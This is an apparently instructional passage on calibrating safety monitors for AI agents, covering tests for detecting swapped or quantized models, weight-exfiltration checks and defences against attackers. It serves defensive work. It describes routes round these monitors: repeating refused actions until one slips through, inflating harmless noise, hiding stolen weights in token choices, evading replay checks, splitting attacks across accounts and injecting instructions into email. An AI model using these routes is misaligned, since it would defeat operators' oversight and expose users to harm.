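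More samples can help if the monitor adds them to the first set. Suppose the email monitor raises an alarm after four disagreements in ten re-runs, then draws ten more re-runs for each flagged call. The table compares ways of using the new results, again for a million actions, 10 of them harmful.

| What happens after the first alarm | False alarms a day | Harmful actions caught, of 10 |
|---|---|---|
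| Keep the alarm | 1,030 | 6.2 |
| Keep it if all 20 re-runs include at least six disagreements | 110 | 6.0 |
| Keep it only if the new ten include at least four disagreements | 1 | 3.8 |
| Repeat the check up to four more times and accept any pass | Almost none | 0.9 |

Counting all 20 re-runs removes nearly 90% of the false alarms and very few of the true ones, because it keeps the evidence from the first ten, which the last two rules discard. These figures assume the same 5% disagreement rate for every harmless call, so the operator should still set the second cut-off using real harmless calls.

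The same problem can arise without anyone re-running the monitor. An agent that proposes a refused action again, perhaps in different words, gets a new verdict each time. If each attempt had an independent 17% chance of getting through, as in Anthropic's small test of real dangerous actions, three attempts would give a 43% chance of at least one success. The system should therefore count earlier refusals against later attempts at the same action, and limit users' own retries. OpenAI tells developers not to retry a blocked workflow automatically, and to have a person compare the agent's actions with the intended task.

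## Checking that the running model is the approved one

A threshold is reliable only for the model and traffic on which the operator calibrated it. Suppose the email monitor raises an alarm when at least four of ten re-runs disagree with the original call. If, for illustration, each re-run has a 5% chance of disagreeing with a harmless call and a 40% chance of disagreeing with a harmful one, the monitor flags 0.1% of harmless calls and 62% of harmful ones. If a new version of the agent disagrees on 10% of harmless re-runs, the monitor flags 1.3% of harmless calls. A service that checks a million actions a day then gets nearly 13,000 false alarms instead of about 1,000, and the reviewers notice immediately. A version that has become more consistent is harder to spot because false alarms would probably fall. If re-runs disagreed with harmful calls only 20% of the time, the monitor would catch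 12% of those calls instead of 62%.

When another company runs the model, the operator may not learn that it has changed. A provider can save money through quantization, which stores the model's weights in fewer bits, or by sending some requests to a cheaper model. Changes also happen by accident. Karvonen and colleagues describe a bug in Anthropic's serving software that for weeks stopped the model from choosing its most likely tokens. As a result, some replies to English prompts contained Thai or Chinese characters.

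The tests an operator can use to detect a changed model depend on what the operator can access. Some need only the text the provider returns, while the most sensitive need the model's weights and either the sampling seed or data from inside the model.

### Comparing distributions of outputs

The approved model's outputs vary from run to run, so one mismatch is weak evidence that the provider is running a different model. A distribution test checks whether many of the provider's outputs could plausibly have come from a reference model, a trusted copy of the approved model that the operator runs.

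Model Equality Testing, as Karvonen and colleagues summarise it, needs only text from the two models. It uses the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD), which compares the similarity of outputs within each group with the similarity between the groups. If *x* and *x′* are outputs from the reference model, *y* and *y′* are outputs from the provider, and *k* measures the similarity of two outputs, then

$$\mathrm{MMD}^2=\mathbb{E}\,k(x,x')+\mathbb{E}\,k(y,y')-2\,\mathbb{E}\,k(x,y)$$

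The test measures how similar two texts are by comparing them position by position. As a simpler example, let *k* be 1 when two email proposals have the same recipient and 0 otherwise. Suppose the reference model picks the finance list 90% of the time and the director 10%, while the provider's model picks them 70% and 30% of the time. Two proposals from the reference model then agree 82% of the time, two from the provider's model agree 58% of the time, and one from each agree 66% of the time. The squared discrepancy is 0.82 + 0.58 − 2 × 0.66 = 0.08. It would be 0 if both models picked recipients with the same probabilities.

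Zhu, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test*, object that this method relies on special queries, which a dishonest provider could recognise and send to the genuine model. Their own test uses ordinary prompts and calls the provider once for each:

1. Get one response to each prompt from the provider and many, typically 100, from the reference model.
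2. Score each response by its log-rank. At every position, the reference model ranks the whole vocabulary from most to least probable, and the score is the average logarithm of the chosen tokens' ranks. A response made up entirely of top-ranked tokens scores 0.
3. Find the share of reference responses that score below the provider's response, breaking ties at random. This gives a number *r* between 0 and 1 for each prompt.
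4. Test whether these numbers are spread evenly.

If the two models are the same, the provider's response is equally likely to take any place among the reference responses, so *r* has a uniform distribution. The Cramér–von Mises statistic measures the departure from it. With *n* prompts and the values of *r* sorted from lowest to highest,

$$W=\sum_{k=1}^{n}\left(r_k-\frac{k-0.5}{n}\right)^2+\frac{1}{12n}$$

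The statistic is 0.43 for four prompts with values of 0.60, 0.70, 0.90 and 0.95, and 0.02 for four evenly spaced values. A real test would use far more prompts.

With the same number of calls to the provider, this test detected more changes than MMD in all of Zhu and colleagues' scenarios. These included quantization, fine-tuning, a hidden system prompt that weakened the model's safety training, and a different model. But the test needs the reference model's token probabilities, so it can be used only on open-weight models or by a company checking its own model. Karvonen and colleagues add that it can't reliably detect quantization to 8 bits.

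### Allowing for differences between honest providers

Honest providers also differ in their temperatures, default system prompts and repetition penalties, and often don't document them. *API-TAIL* (2026), from the company TokenRhythm Technologies, recalibrated adapted versions of both tests to tolerate this variation. With 200 requests, neither test had any power to detect a provider that answered 10% of them with a different model.

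The company's own method first measures how surprising each response is under the claimed model. If *sₜ* is the negative logarithm of the probability of token *t*, and *Hₜ* and *σₜ²* are the mean and variance that the model predicts for it, the score is

$$z=\frac{\sum_t (s_t-H_t)}{\sqrt{\sum_t \sigma_t^2}}$$

The method then finds the temperature at which the batch's scores add up to nearly zero. This removes most shifts that affect every response, such as a different sampling temperature. Responses from a substitute model should still stand out, so the method counts the responses that score above 3 and compares that number with the highest count that honest configurations normally produce.

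On 26 endpoints that appeared honest, the false alarm rate was never above 6.9%. With 200 requests and 10% substitution, the power was at least 69% in 13 of 16 tests. But in one test using a provider's default settings, the method never detected the previous release of Qwen served from its developer's platform, even with 400 requests. The comparison with the older tests comes from the developer of a rival method, whose adaptations may have weakened those tests. Still, any test that tolerates more honest variation loses some power.

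An operator who wants to protect a monitor's calibration should allow less variation than an auditor looking for fraud. In the customer-support example, lowering the temperature from 1 to 0.5 raises the chance that two runs agree from 47% to 76%. A provider may make that change honestly, and a test that adjusts for temperature is designed not to flag it, but a disagreement monitor would need a new threshold. The operator should therefore compare the provider's running model with the exact configuration used for calibration.

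### Betting on a change in behaviour

Many differences in wording have no effect on safety. *An Auditing Test to Detect Behavioral Shift in Language Models* (Richter, He and colleagues, 2024) compares a behaviour score, such as the toxicity of a response, instead of the text. The test is anytime-valid, so an operator can check the result after every batch of prompts.

The approved model and the current one answer the same prompt, and a scoring function gives their answers scores *b* and *b′* between 0 and 1. A small neural network, *φ*, converts each score into a stake. The betting score, by which the test multiplies its wealth, is

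$$S=\frac{1+\varphi(b)-\varphi(b')}{e^{\varepsilon}}$$

*φ* is trained on earlier prompts to give high values to scores typical of the approved model and low values to scores typical of the current one. Suppose *φ* is 0.2 for a toxicity of 0.1 and −0.2 for a toxicity of 0.6, and *ε* is 0. The wealth is multiplied by 1.4 if the approved model scores 0.1 and the current one 0.6, and by 0.6 if the scores are reversed. When the models behave alike, these two outcomes are equally likely, so the expected factor is 1 and Ville's inequality limits the probability of a false alarm. With a 5% limit, the alarm is raised when the wealth reaches 20, which takes nine gains of 1.4 in a row.

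The tolerance *ε* allows for harmless change. Richter and colleagues define the distance between two models as the largest average value of *φ*(*b*) − *φ*(*b′*) that any permitted network can achieve. If this distance is at most *ε*, the numerator of *S* averages at most 1 + *ε*, which is no more than *e*^*ε*, so the expected factor is at most 1. A tolerance of 0.0038 barely affects one bet but divides the wealth by about 45 over 1,000 prompts, so to be detected, a real change has to increase the wealth faster than the tolerance reduces it.

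Richter and colleagues chose a tolerance of 0.0038 by measuring the distance between Llama 3 8B and the same model with different sampling settings. An operator could measure the distance produced by a change known to be acceptable and use that as the tolerance.

The main experiment used three models fine-tuned to remove their safety training, with ten checkpoints of each, altered to different degrees. With no tolerance and up to 2,000 prompts, the test detected almost 80% of even the least altered checkpoints, and it needed fewer prompts to detect the more heavily altered ones. In comparisons of each model with itself under different seeds, false positives stayed below 5%. There were only 24 of these comparisons per model, so the mathematical guarantee is better evidence for the 5% limit than the experiment is.

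They also fine-tuned Llama 3 on five groups of tasks unrelated to toxicity. All five versions became more toxic, and the test detected every one at the 0.0038 tolerance. One of them, whose tasks included describing code and detecting stereotypes, was further from the original than a version deliberately trained to refuse less. An operator therefore has good reason to test behaviours that an update was not meant to affect.

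For the email monitor, the behaviour score could be the share of re-runs that disagree with a proposal, since the threshold depends directly on that share. The operator would need access to the approved model or to scores saved from it. The test is not designed to detect isolated changes such as backdoors, which are hidden behaviours triggered by rare inputs. If a backdoor affects one prompt in 10,000, a test of 2,000 prompts has only an 18% chance of including an affected prompt. The test also needs a reliable score, and designing one for a behaviour such as deception is an open problem.

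### Replaying a response with a shared seed

An operator who has the weights and knows the seed can check individual tokens. Karvonen and colleagues' Token-DiFR does this for Gumbel-Max sampling, the method described earlier that adds random noise to each logit and picks the largest total. For token *i*, with logit *ℓᵢ* and temperature *T*, the noise comes from a uniform random number *uᵢ*:

$$g_i=-\ln(-\ln u_i),\qquad \text{chosen token}=\arg\max_i\,(\ell_i+T g_i)$$

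This selects each token with its softmax probability. Dividing the total by *T*, negating it and exponentiating gives −ln *uᵢ* / *e*^(*ℓᵢ*/*T*), which behaves like a random waiting time with rate *e*^(*ℓᵢ*/*T*). The largest total corresponds to the shortest wait. The chance that a given wait is the shortest is its rate divided by the sum of all the rates, which is the softmax formula.

The seed fixes the noise, so the verifier can recompute every total. If the provider reports token *t*\*, its score is the amount by which it falls short of the verifier's choice:

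$$\delta(t^*)=\max_i(\ell_i+T g_i)-(\ell_{t^*}+T g_{t^*})$$

Suppose the email agent is about to write one of three recipients, each a single token, at temperature 1.

| Token | Logit | Noise from the seed | Total | Score if the provider reports it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finance | 2.00 | 0.40 | 2.40 | 0 |
| Director | 1.50 | 0.88 | 2.38 | 0.02 |
| Auditor | 0.20 | −0.30 | −0.10 | 2.50 |

The verifier would choose "finance". If rounding on the provider's hardware lowered the logit for "finance" by 0.03, an honest provider would choose "director" instead, but "director" would score only 0.02. Rounding can't plausibly explain a choice of "auditor", which scores 2.50. Without the seed, "auditor" would look like an unlikely but legitimate draw.

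The verifier feeds the finished response through the reference model in one pass, which is three to five times faster than generating it. The method caps very large scores so that a few tokens can't dominate the average, then averages the scores over many tokens. The threshold comes from responses generated on trusted hardware.

### How much text a replay needs

Karvonen and colleagues report that over 98% of tokens match exactly between an honest provider and the verifier. The figure varies with the model and hardware. It means little without a comparison, because many tokens are so predictable that almost any setup would choose them. The table shows the match rates when the reference model ran on an H200 GPU.

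| Provider's setup | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen3-30B |
|---|---|---|
| Honest, on an A100 GPU | 99% | 97% |
| Weights quantized to 4 bits | 92% | 93% |
| Temperature 1.1 instead of 1.0 | 97% | 99% |
| Wrong seed | 76% | 85% |

Even the 4-bit model produces the expected token more than 90% of the time, so detection depends on combining many small differences. The next table gives the AUROC for Qwen3-30B, counting only false alarm rates below 1%. The key-value (KV) cache stores intermediate results for earlier tokens, and some providers compress it to 8 bits.

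| Tokens checked | 4-bit weights | 8-bit KV cache | Temperature 1.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.79 | 0.54 | 0.50 |
| 300 | 0.98 | 0.59 | 0.50 |
| 1,000 | 1.00 | 0.72 | 0.50 |
| 3,000 | 1.00 | 0.93 | 0.50 |
| 10,000 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.50 |

The main result, an AUROC above 0.999 for detecting 4-bit quantization within 300 tokens, covers all false alarm rates. The 0.98 in the table is more relevant to an operator who can't accept many false alarms.

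The temperature change went undetected because of hardware differences. The honest calibration data combined several hardware setups, and the honest A100 matched fewer tokens than the H200 running at the wrong temperature, so no threshold on the average score could separate the two. When the provider and verifier used the same hardware and software, a few thousand tokens were enough to detect even this change. An operator should therefore match the provider's setup as closely as possible.

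The operator also has to decide which differences count as honest. Karvonen and colleagues excluded one software implementation of Qwen3-30B from the calibration data because it differed from the reference about as much as the compressed KV cache did.

If the provider won't share seeds, the verifier can measure the average surprise of the tokens under the reference model. This method needs roughly five to ten times as many samples to detect problems such as quantization, and a dishonest provider can defeat it. Karvonen and colleagues lowered the temperature of a quantized model until its average surprise matched the original's. This reduced the method's detection to near chance, but Token-DiFR still worked.

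At temperature zero, replay needs no seed. In November 2025, Karvonen and colleagues used this to check five public services running Llama 3.1 8B, with about 500,000 tokens from each. Groq's and SiliconFlow's outputs were consistent with the number formats they advertised. The other three differed more, but two of them used an older prompt template, which probably explains much of the difference. A large difference shows that something departs from the specification, but not that the model is worse. A provider could also evade this check by running the approved model only for requests at temperature zero.

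### Checking the model's internal activations

A provider willing to record internal data can offer a more sensitive check. Activation-DiFR multiplies the model's internal activations by a random matrix that the provider and verifier both know, which compresses thousands of numbers into a short fingerprint. The provider sends the fingerprint with the response, and the verifier measures its distance from a recomputed one. This distance can reveal a difference even when the tokens match. For Qwen3-30B, two tokens were enough to detect 4-bit quantization with an AUROC above 0.999. Across the tests, the method needed 25% to 75% less extra data than TOPLOC, an earlier fingerprinting method.

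Fingerprints don't verify how the provider chose the tokens. A provider could write any text, run it through the approved model, and send genuine fingerprints of that text. Token-DiFR does check how the tokens were chosen, so Karvonen and colleagues recommend using both methods for critical applications. A cryptographic proof that the provider did the computation correctly would give a stronger guarantee, but one recent system takes about 2,646 seconds per token for a 7-billion-parameter model.

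### Preventing weight theft through ordinary responses

The same replay can limit theft of the model's weights. Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration*, consider an attacker who controls the server and hides the weights in ordinary responses by choosing tokens according to a code. A free choice among *m* tokens can carry log₂ *m* bits, or about 17 bits for a vocabulary of 150,000. With a fixed seed, the verifier accepts only tokens that an honest server could have produced, allowing for small numerical differences. In most positions only one token qualifies, so the attacker can't hide any information there.

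On Qwen3-30B, this cut the information an attacker could send to under 0.5% of the original amount, so the theft would take at least 200 times as long. Stealing a one-terabyte model from servers that send 1,000 gigabytes a day would take more than 200 days instead of about one, which leaves more time to discover the compromised server. Rinberg and colleagues give the false alarm rate as 0.01% in their list of contributions but as 1% in the abstract. A million checks of harmless output would produce 100 false alarms at the lower rate and 10,000 at the higher. Kezins (2026), in *Adversarial Entropy Inflation Against Gumbel-Based Inference Verification*, found that hostile inputs can roughly halve the slowdown, so a threshold calibrated only on ordinary traffic is not enough.

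### What replay cannot show

A perfect replay shows that the provider ran the approved model as specified, but that model may still behave badly. If the email agent follows a planted instruction, the reference model will follow it too, given the same input and seed, and every token will score 0. Replay also won't detect a backdoor that was already in the model when the operator approved it. Rinberg and colleagues likewise exclude the case where a model reveals its own weights as part of its intended behaviour.

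Replay therefore can't replace the comparison monitor, which looks for harmful actions. It also can't show whether the traffic has changed. If the same model receives more ambiguous requests than it did during calibration, the harmless disagreement rate will rise even though every token passes the replay.

### Testing a monitor's assumptions while it runs

An operator can test an assumption about traffic with another betting game. Suppose the email monitor's calibration assumes that runs disagree on at most 7% of harmless calls. Nearly all live calls are harmless, so the operator can re-run every call once and check for disagreement without labelling any calls. The operator multiplies the wealth by 0.12/0.07, or 1.71, after each disagreement and by 0.88/0.93, or 0.95, after each agreement. If the true rate is 7% or lower, the expected factor is at most 1. If the true rate has risen to 12%,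 the wealth reaches 20 after about 190 calls.

*Anytime-Valid Monitoring of Robust Stochastic Models* (Kurečka, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2026) covers such tests for systems that move between states, such as robots. Its models give a range for each probability because a single estimate is almost certainly slightly wrong. Kurečka and colleagues prove that, for a broad class of these models, any monitor with a valid false alarm limit can be replaced by a betting monitor that raises its alarm at least as early.

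Detection speed depends greatly on what the monitor bets on. In one example, a robot moves along a line of 13 cells. The model allows each move to succeed 65% to 85% of the time, but an unmodelled wind makes 95% of moves to the right succeed and only 55% of moves to the left. The table shows the average time to an alarm when the robot tries to move left 90% of the time.

| What the monitor uses | Steps to an alarm |
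|---|---|
| The true probabilities, as an ideal reference | 130 |
| The robot's position before and after each move | 350 |
| Only the probability the model gave to each outcome | 1,200 |
| A separate estimate for every cell and move | 2,100 |

When the robot tried to move left and right equally often, the monitor that used only the predicted probabilities couldn't detect the wind. Moves to the right succeeded more often than the model predicted and moves to the left less often, so the errors cancelled out. An email monitor could have the same problem. If disagreement rose on calls with two possible recipients and fell on the rest, the average could stay at 5% while false alarms increased. The operator could run separate bets for different kinds of call and average their wealth, which keeps the overall false alarm guarantee.

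Giacobbe, Henzinger and colleagues (2026) test a different kind of assumption in *Runtime Monitoring of Supermartingale Certificates*. A supermartingale certificate is a proof based on a quantity, such as a robot's distance from its target, whose expected value must fall by a minimum amount at each step. Because the quantity may still rise by chance on any one step, their monitor bets that it will fall too little on average.

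The monitor detected large violations reliably but often missed small ones. With one controller's corrections weakened by 20%, every version of the monitor detected the problem in all 50 runs. With a 5% reduction, the condition failed at every step, yet the three versions raised alarms in only 12, 16 and 19 runs. The lack of an alarm is therefore weak evidence that an assumption holds. These experiments used control systems. Applying the tests to language models would require a suitable quantity to bet on.

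### Monitoring when labels arrive late

Tests without labels can show that the disagreement rate has changed, but not whether the monitor is making more mistakes. An operator may learn the right answer only days later, when a user complains or an investigator finishes a case. Meanwhile, a judge model can label every case immediately, though with some errors.

Zhang, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts*, combine many such synthetic labels with a few true ones. In its basic form, the correction adds the judge's average error on the truly labelled cases:

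$$\hat R=\text{average synthetic label}+\text{average of (true label}-\text{synthetic label)}$$

If the judge estimates an error rate of 35% but overestimates the rate by 5 percentage points on the labelled cases, the corrected estimate is 30%. The method then calculates an anytime-valid lower bound on the average error rate so far. It raises an alarm when this bound exceeds the original rate by more than a chosen tolerance.

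*Scientific Validity of PPI Mean Monitoring*, from the documentation of the Python library GLIDE, tests the method on simulated data. Each of 100 batches had 160 cases, 40 of them with true labels, and the limit on false alarms was 20% over the whole run. When a new confidence interval was checked after every batch, the false alarm rate eventually exceeded this limit, while the rate for the anytime-valid methods stayed near zero. When the error rate jumped, the version that also used synthetic labels detected the change more often and sooner than the version that used only true labels.

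The simulation suits the method because the judge's labels correlated strongly with the truth and the error rate was 30%. At a false alarm rate of 0.1%, 40 labelled cases would usually contain no errors, so an operator would need to label far more cases, or sample mostly from those near the threshold and reweight them.

Some changes can't be detected without true labels. Solozobov (2026), in *Evidence Sufficiency Under Delayed Ground Truth*, tested this by adding artificial changes to about 590,000 card transactions. A combination of label-free measures detected every change that affected the inputs, but never one that affected only which transactions were fraudulent. In the email agent's case, criminals might take over a supplier's address. The requests and tool calls would look the same as before, but sending the figures there would now be harmful. Solozobov used a deliberately simple model,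 but the conclusion also follows logically, because a measure that uses only inputs and outputs can't change when neither does. The operator therefore has to obtain some true labels regularly, even when no other check raises an alarm.

### When to recalibrate

No fixed schedule suits every deployment, and Solozobov leaves each operator to decide how much evidence should trigger action. The clearest reason to recalibrate is a known change, such as a new version of the monitored model or judge, a different temperature or system prompt, a new tool, or a change in the number of re-runs. An alarm from any of the tests above is a reason to investigate and, if the change is real, to recalibrate.

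The operator can tell a change in the model from a change in traffic by rerunning the stored calibration inputs. If their scores have shifted, the model, the monitor or the serving setup has changed, and the provider may need to restore the approved configuration. If only the live scores have shifted, the cause is probably the traffic, and the operator needs a calibration set drawn from recent requests.

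An operator can set a new threshold for false alarms without paying reviewers to label cases. The order-statistic rule needs 2,995 harmless cases for a 0.1% target, which would cost about $15,000 to label at $5 per review. If only 10 actions in a million are harmful, though, 2,995 random live calls will contain an average of 0.03 harmful ones, so the operator can usually treat them all as harmless. This assumption would be unsafe during a wave of attacks. To check the miss rate, the operator also has to run the known harmful cases through the new configuration.

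Until the new threshold is ready, the operator can send more calls to people, especially calls that are hard to undo, such as payments. Cases from before the change should not go into the new calibration set, because they no longer represent the cases the monitor will handle.

Restarting a test after each recalibration also adds another chance of a false alarm. With twelve independent tests a year, each limited to a 5% chance, the chance of at least one false alarm could reach 46%. A limit of 0.4% per test would keep the yearly chance below 5%, but each test would then need more evidence to detect a real change.

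## Attackers who exploit random variation

The calculations so far have assumed that cases don't react to the monitor. An attacker, though, can see which attempts get through and choose the next one accordingly. Random variation then leaves the monitor with three weaknesses:

- An attacker with unlimited retries needs the monitor to miss only once.
- A harmful case that scores near the threshold gets a verdict close to a coin toss.
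- An attacker can make ordinary traffic look noisier, which puts pressure on the operator to loosen the threshold.

The email monitor that raises an alarm after four disagreements in ten re-runs has all of these weaknesses. It misses 38% of harmful calls at the illustrative 40% disagreement rate, and 51% if the rate is 35%. At the 35% rate, an attacker who gets two checks passes at least one of them 76% of the time.

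Suppose an attacker sends enough harmless requests that disagree 30% of the time to make up 1% of traffic. The share of harmless calls that raise an alarm rises from 0.10% to 0.45%. To bring that share back to 0.1% or less, the operator would have to require six disagreements, and the monitor would then catch 17% of harmful calls instead of 62%. An operator should therefore find out which accounts or senders are causing a rise in false alarms before changing the threshold.

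### How retries add up

If each try independently has a probability *p* of slipping through, the chance of at least one success in *N* tries is

$$1-(1-p)^N$$

A 1% chance of success per try becomes a 63% chance of at least one success over 100 tries. Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, give a similar example and warn that this calculation may not hold when requests differ in difficulty or when the attacker adapts. The table shows how much differences in difficulty matter. In all three rows, the average chance of success on a single try is 1%.

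| How the 1% average arises | 1 try | 10 tries | 100 tries | 1,000 tries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every request passes 1% of the time | 1% | 9.6% | 63% | Almost 100% |
| Most requests almost never pass, a few pass often | 1% | 7.0% | 22% | 37% |
| 2% of requests pass half the time, the rest never | 1% | 2.0% | 2.0% | 2.0% |

An operator who tests each harmful case once can't tell these situations apart. The last row may also be unsafe, because an attacker who can choose among many requests can look for one of the 2% and use it repeatedly.

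Real attackers keep trying after they fail. *LLMail-Inject* (2025) describes a public challenge in which teams tried to plant instructions that would hijack an email assistant. Teams that eventually got past a defence made an average of 89 submissions before their first success against a text classifier, 159 against a detector called TaskTracker and 506 against a language model acting as judge. These averages don't translate into a fixed chance of success per try, because the counts varied enormously between teams and teams could learn from each failure. But they do show that a detector can make an attack several times more work without stopping it.

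### Estimating the risk from a few tries

Testing every harmful case thousands of times is expensive. Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, predict the result of many tries from a small number. They assume that each request has its own fixed chance of success and that these chances follow a Beta distribution, a flexible family of curves between 0 and 1 with two parameters, *α* and *β*. The method has three steps:

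1. Try each of the harmful requests *n* times and count its successes, *k*.
2. Find the *α* and *β* that make all the counts most likely. Under the assumption, each count has a Beta-Binomial distribution, where *B* is the beta function:

$$P(k)=\binom{n}{k}\frac{B(k+\alpha,\;n-k+\beta)}{B(\alpha,\beta)}$$

3. Use these parameters to predict the share of requests that would resist *N* tries. Here Γ is the gamma function, which extends the factorial to fractions:

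$$P(\text{no success in }N)=\frac{\Gamma(\alpha+\beta)\,\Gamma(\beta+N)}{\Gamma(\beta)\,\Gamma(\alpha+\beta+N)}\approx\frac{\Gamma(\alpha+\beta)}{\Gamma(\beta)}\,N^{-\alpha}$$

The middle row of the table above uses this formula with *α* = 0.1 and *β* = 9.9.

The version that worked best starts from the observed share of requests, *Sₙ*, that succeeded at least once in *n* tries, and uses only *α* to extend it:

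$$\hat S_N=1-(1-S_n)\left(\frac{n}{N}\right)^{\alpha}$$

If 70% of requests have succeeded within 100 tries and *α* is 0.3, the predicted share after 1,000 tries is 1 − 0.3 × 0.1^0.3, or 85%. A naive method that uses each request's observed success rate as its true rate would still predict about 70%, because a request that failed all 100 tries gets a rate of zero.

Feng and colleagues tested the method on 159 harmful requests with three kinds of jailbreak, two models and two judges. From 100 tries per request, they predicted the success rate at 1,000 tries with an average error of 1.66 percentage points, compared with 12.04 for the naive method. The largest error was an underestimate of about 6 points. The method also worked with fewer tries. In one test, it used ten tries per request to predict a success rate of 93.1% at 50 tries. The true rate was 93.3%, and the naive method predicted 70.6%.

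In one study, an attack that was less successful than another on a single try overtook it by the fifteenth. Comparing attacks on single tries can therefore point an operator to the wrong weakness. The study's estimates apply only to the requests, model and judge used to produce them. An operator could apply the same method to a monitor by counting each harmful call that passes as a successful attack.

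### The dispute over very large numbers of tries

In the Beta model, the share of requests that have not yet succeeded follows a power law, so every tenfold increase in tries divides it by the same factor, 10^*α*. Biroli (2026) disputes this in *Escaping Alignment*. In tests with up to 10,000 randomly altered versions of each of 400 harmful requests, the exponent *α* rose from about 0.1 at two tries to more than 2 within the first thousand.

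Biroli instead models the chances of success with a distribution close to the log-normal, in which the logarithms of those chances follow a bell curve. This makes very resistant requests rarer than in the Beta model. With both models fitted to results for up to 100 altered versions, the log-normal model's predictions of the share of requests still resisting were typically off by a factor of about 1.2. The Beta model's were off by a factor of 1.7 on one Qwen model and 1.9 on another. On the smaller Qwen model, the two were equally accurate up to about 300 tries.

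Halder, Banerjee and Pehlevan (2026), in *Jailbreak Scaling Laws for Large Language Models*, propose a third shape. They find a power law for weak attacks and a much faster, exponential decline for strong ones:

$$P(\text{no success in }N)\approx C\,N^{-\nu}e^{-\mu N}$$

The constant *μ* is above zero when even the most resistant request has some minimum chance of failing on each try. In tests, a strong model under attack still followed the power law, but a small Llama model deviated from it substantially.

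Biroli argues that the exponential decline in the 400-request data comes from the size of the test set. Once attacks have succeeded on every request but the hardest, their constant success rate on that request makes the rest of the curve exponential, whatever the general law is. This is a good reason to distrust the far end of any curve from a few hundred requests. It doesn't refute Halder and colleagues, because they studied attack strings optimised in advance and Biroli's model covers only independent random alterations.

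The judge's errors also add uncertainty. In a human audit of one model's responses, only 14% of those flagged by Biroli's main judge were harmful, compared with 79% of those flagged by a stricter judge. The log-normal model predicted better with either judge, but the absolute success rates depend heavily on which judge the tester uses. An operator can avoid having to settle the dispute by limiting attackers to a number of tries that can be tested directly.

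### Remembering earlier verdicts

A monitor can limit retries by storing its verdict on each request and returning it when an equivalent request arrives. An attacker who repeats the same call 100 times then gets one random draw instead of 100, so a 1% chance of slipping through stays at 1%. If the attacker can find ten versions that the monitor treats as different, the chance rises to 9.6%.

For the email agent, ordinary code can treat two calls as equivalent if they have the same recipient and attachment. Free text needs a looser rule, and a small change in wording can cross the cutoff of any such rule, as with the tolerances in N-version programming. An operator can also treat the retries themselves as evidence of an attack. *LLM-enabled Applications Require System-Level Threat Monitoring* (2026) recommends watching for many near-duplicates of requests the system has already denied, a strong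 sign that someone is searching for a jailbreak.

In *Clustering-Based Stateful Defences Won't Prevent Iterative Jailbreaking*, Sabolić, Basani and colleagues (2026) tested a defence that groups similar requests from all users and blocks a group once a language model judges it harmful. The defence cut the success rate of one automated attack from 77% to 0% and of another from 80% to 9%. But it blocked 3.5% of honest requests, compared with 0.35% for a classifier that judged each request separately. Attackers who adapted to the defence could get past it or increase its false alarms.

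Stored verdicts can also be wrong. If the monitor stores a false alarm, the honest user stays blocked until a person corrects it. A stored pass is more dangerous, because the same call may become harmful when a new message reaches the mailbox. It is therefore safer to apply a stored refusal to all equivalent calls, but a stored pass only when the entire input is identical. If the monitor also stores the samples, it can add new re-runs to them on each retry, as described earlier, rather than discard the earlier evidence.

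### Adding up evidence across an account

An attacker who keeps changing the request will still raise alarms, and the operator can count them. *Benchmarking Misuse Mitigation Against Covert Adversaries* (2025) describes defences that record a user's requests and the model's responses, and block the user once the accumulated evidence points to misuse.

Suppose, for illustration, that each harmful try has an 80% chance of raising an alarm and a 1% chance of succeeding unnoticed. The other 19% of tries fail without an alarm and change nothing. Among the tries that do matter, 1 in 81 is a success, so suspending the account at its first alarm limits the attacker's chance of ever succeeding to 1.2%. If *a* is the chance of an alarm, *s* the chance of an unnoticed success and *m* the number of alarms that leads to suspension, the limit is

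$$1-\left(\frac{a}{a+s}\right)^m$$

Allowing three alarms before suspension raises the limit on the attacker's chance of success to 3.7%. That limit holds however many times the attacker tries. Without suspension, an attacker who tried 100 times would have a 63% chance of succeeding at least once.

Honest users also trigger alarms. The next table adds an honest user who makes ten calls a day for 30 days. Each call has an independent 0.1% chance of triggering a false alarm.

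| Suspension at | Attacker ever succeeds | Honest user suspended within 30 days |
|---|---|---|
| First alarm | 1.2% | 26% |
| Second alarm | 2.5% | 3.7% |
| Third alarm | 3.7% | 0.4% |

False alarms tend to fall on the same people, so waiting for the third alarm before suspending an account can still penalise harmless users. A user whose harmless calls disagree 30% of the time would raise an alarm on about a third of them and lose the account after about nine calls. Alarms that a reviewer has cleared should therefore not count towards suspension.

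In the email example, the attacker is often an outsider who has written to the user, so suspending the user's account would punish the victim. The operator should instead collect evidence against the sender and, after one or more alarms, stop the agent from reading that sender's mail.

Both versions fail if an attacker can easily get new accounts or addresses. An attacker with a 1.2% chance of success per account has a 46% chance with 50 accounts. *Stateful Online Monitoring Catches Distributed Agent Attacks* (Brown, Bhargav and colleagues, 2026) describes a monitor that pools weak evidence across accounts. It scores each request, groups it with related requests from other users, and has a language model examine the group when enough suspicion has built up. In simulated traffic, it detected attacks spread over several accounts about 30% earlier than a standard monitor and added negligible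 delay to about 99% of requests. Its advantage shrank as honest traffic grew, which is a concern for a large service.

*Decomposition Attacks Across Unlinkable Identities* (Sun, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes a theoretical limit on defences against attackers who divide a harmful task into requests that honest users also make, send them from accounts that the service can't link, and combine the answers elsewhere. If the attacker gets only one attempt at each request, the defence can still work when honest users return through recognisable accounts, because the attacker's new accounts stand out.

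Retries remove this advantage. Sun and colleagues prove that if a defence blocks honest users at any fixed low rate, the attacker's chance of success approaches certainty as retries increase. They tested ten defences with a limit of 1% on blocked honest requests of the same kind, and none both stopped the attacks and stayed within the limit. On kinds of task that were new to the defences, attacks succeeded at least 99% of the time on the first attempt. The proof assumes that nothing links the attacker's accounts and that new ones are free. An operator can change those conditions by verifying identities, charging for accounts or limiting what a new account may do.

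### Keeping random choices private

An attacker who can predict the monitor's random draws can test inputs elsewhere until one passes, then submit only that one. The operator should therefore keep the seeds secret from users. If a second party checks the model by replaying responses from the same seed, the operator should share the seed only with that party.

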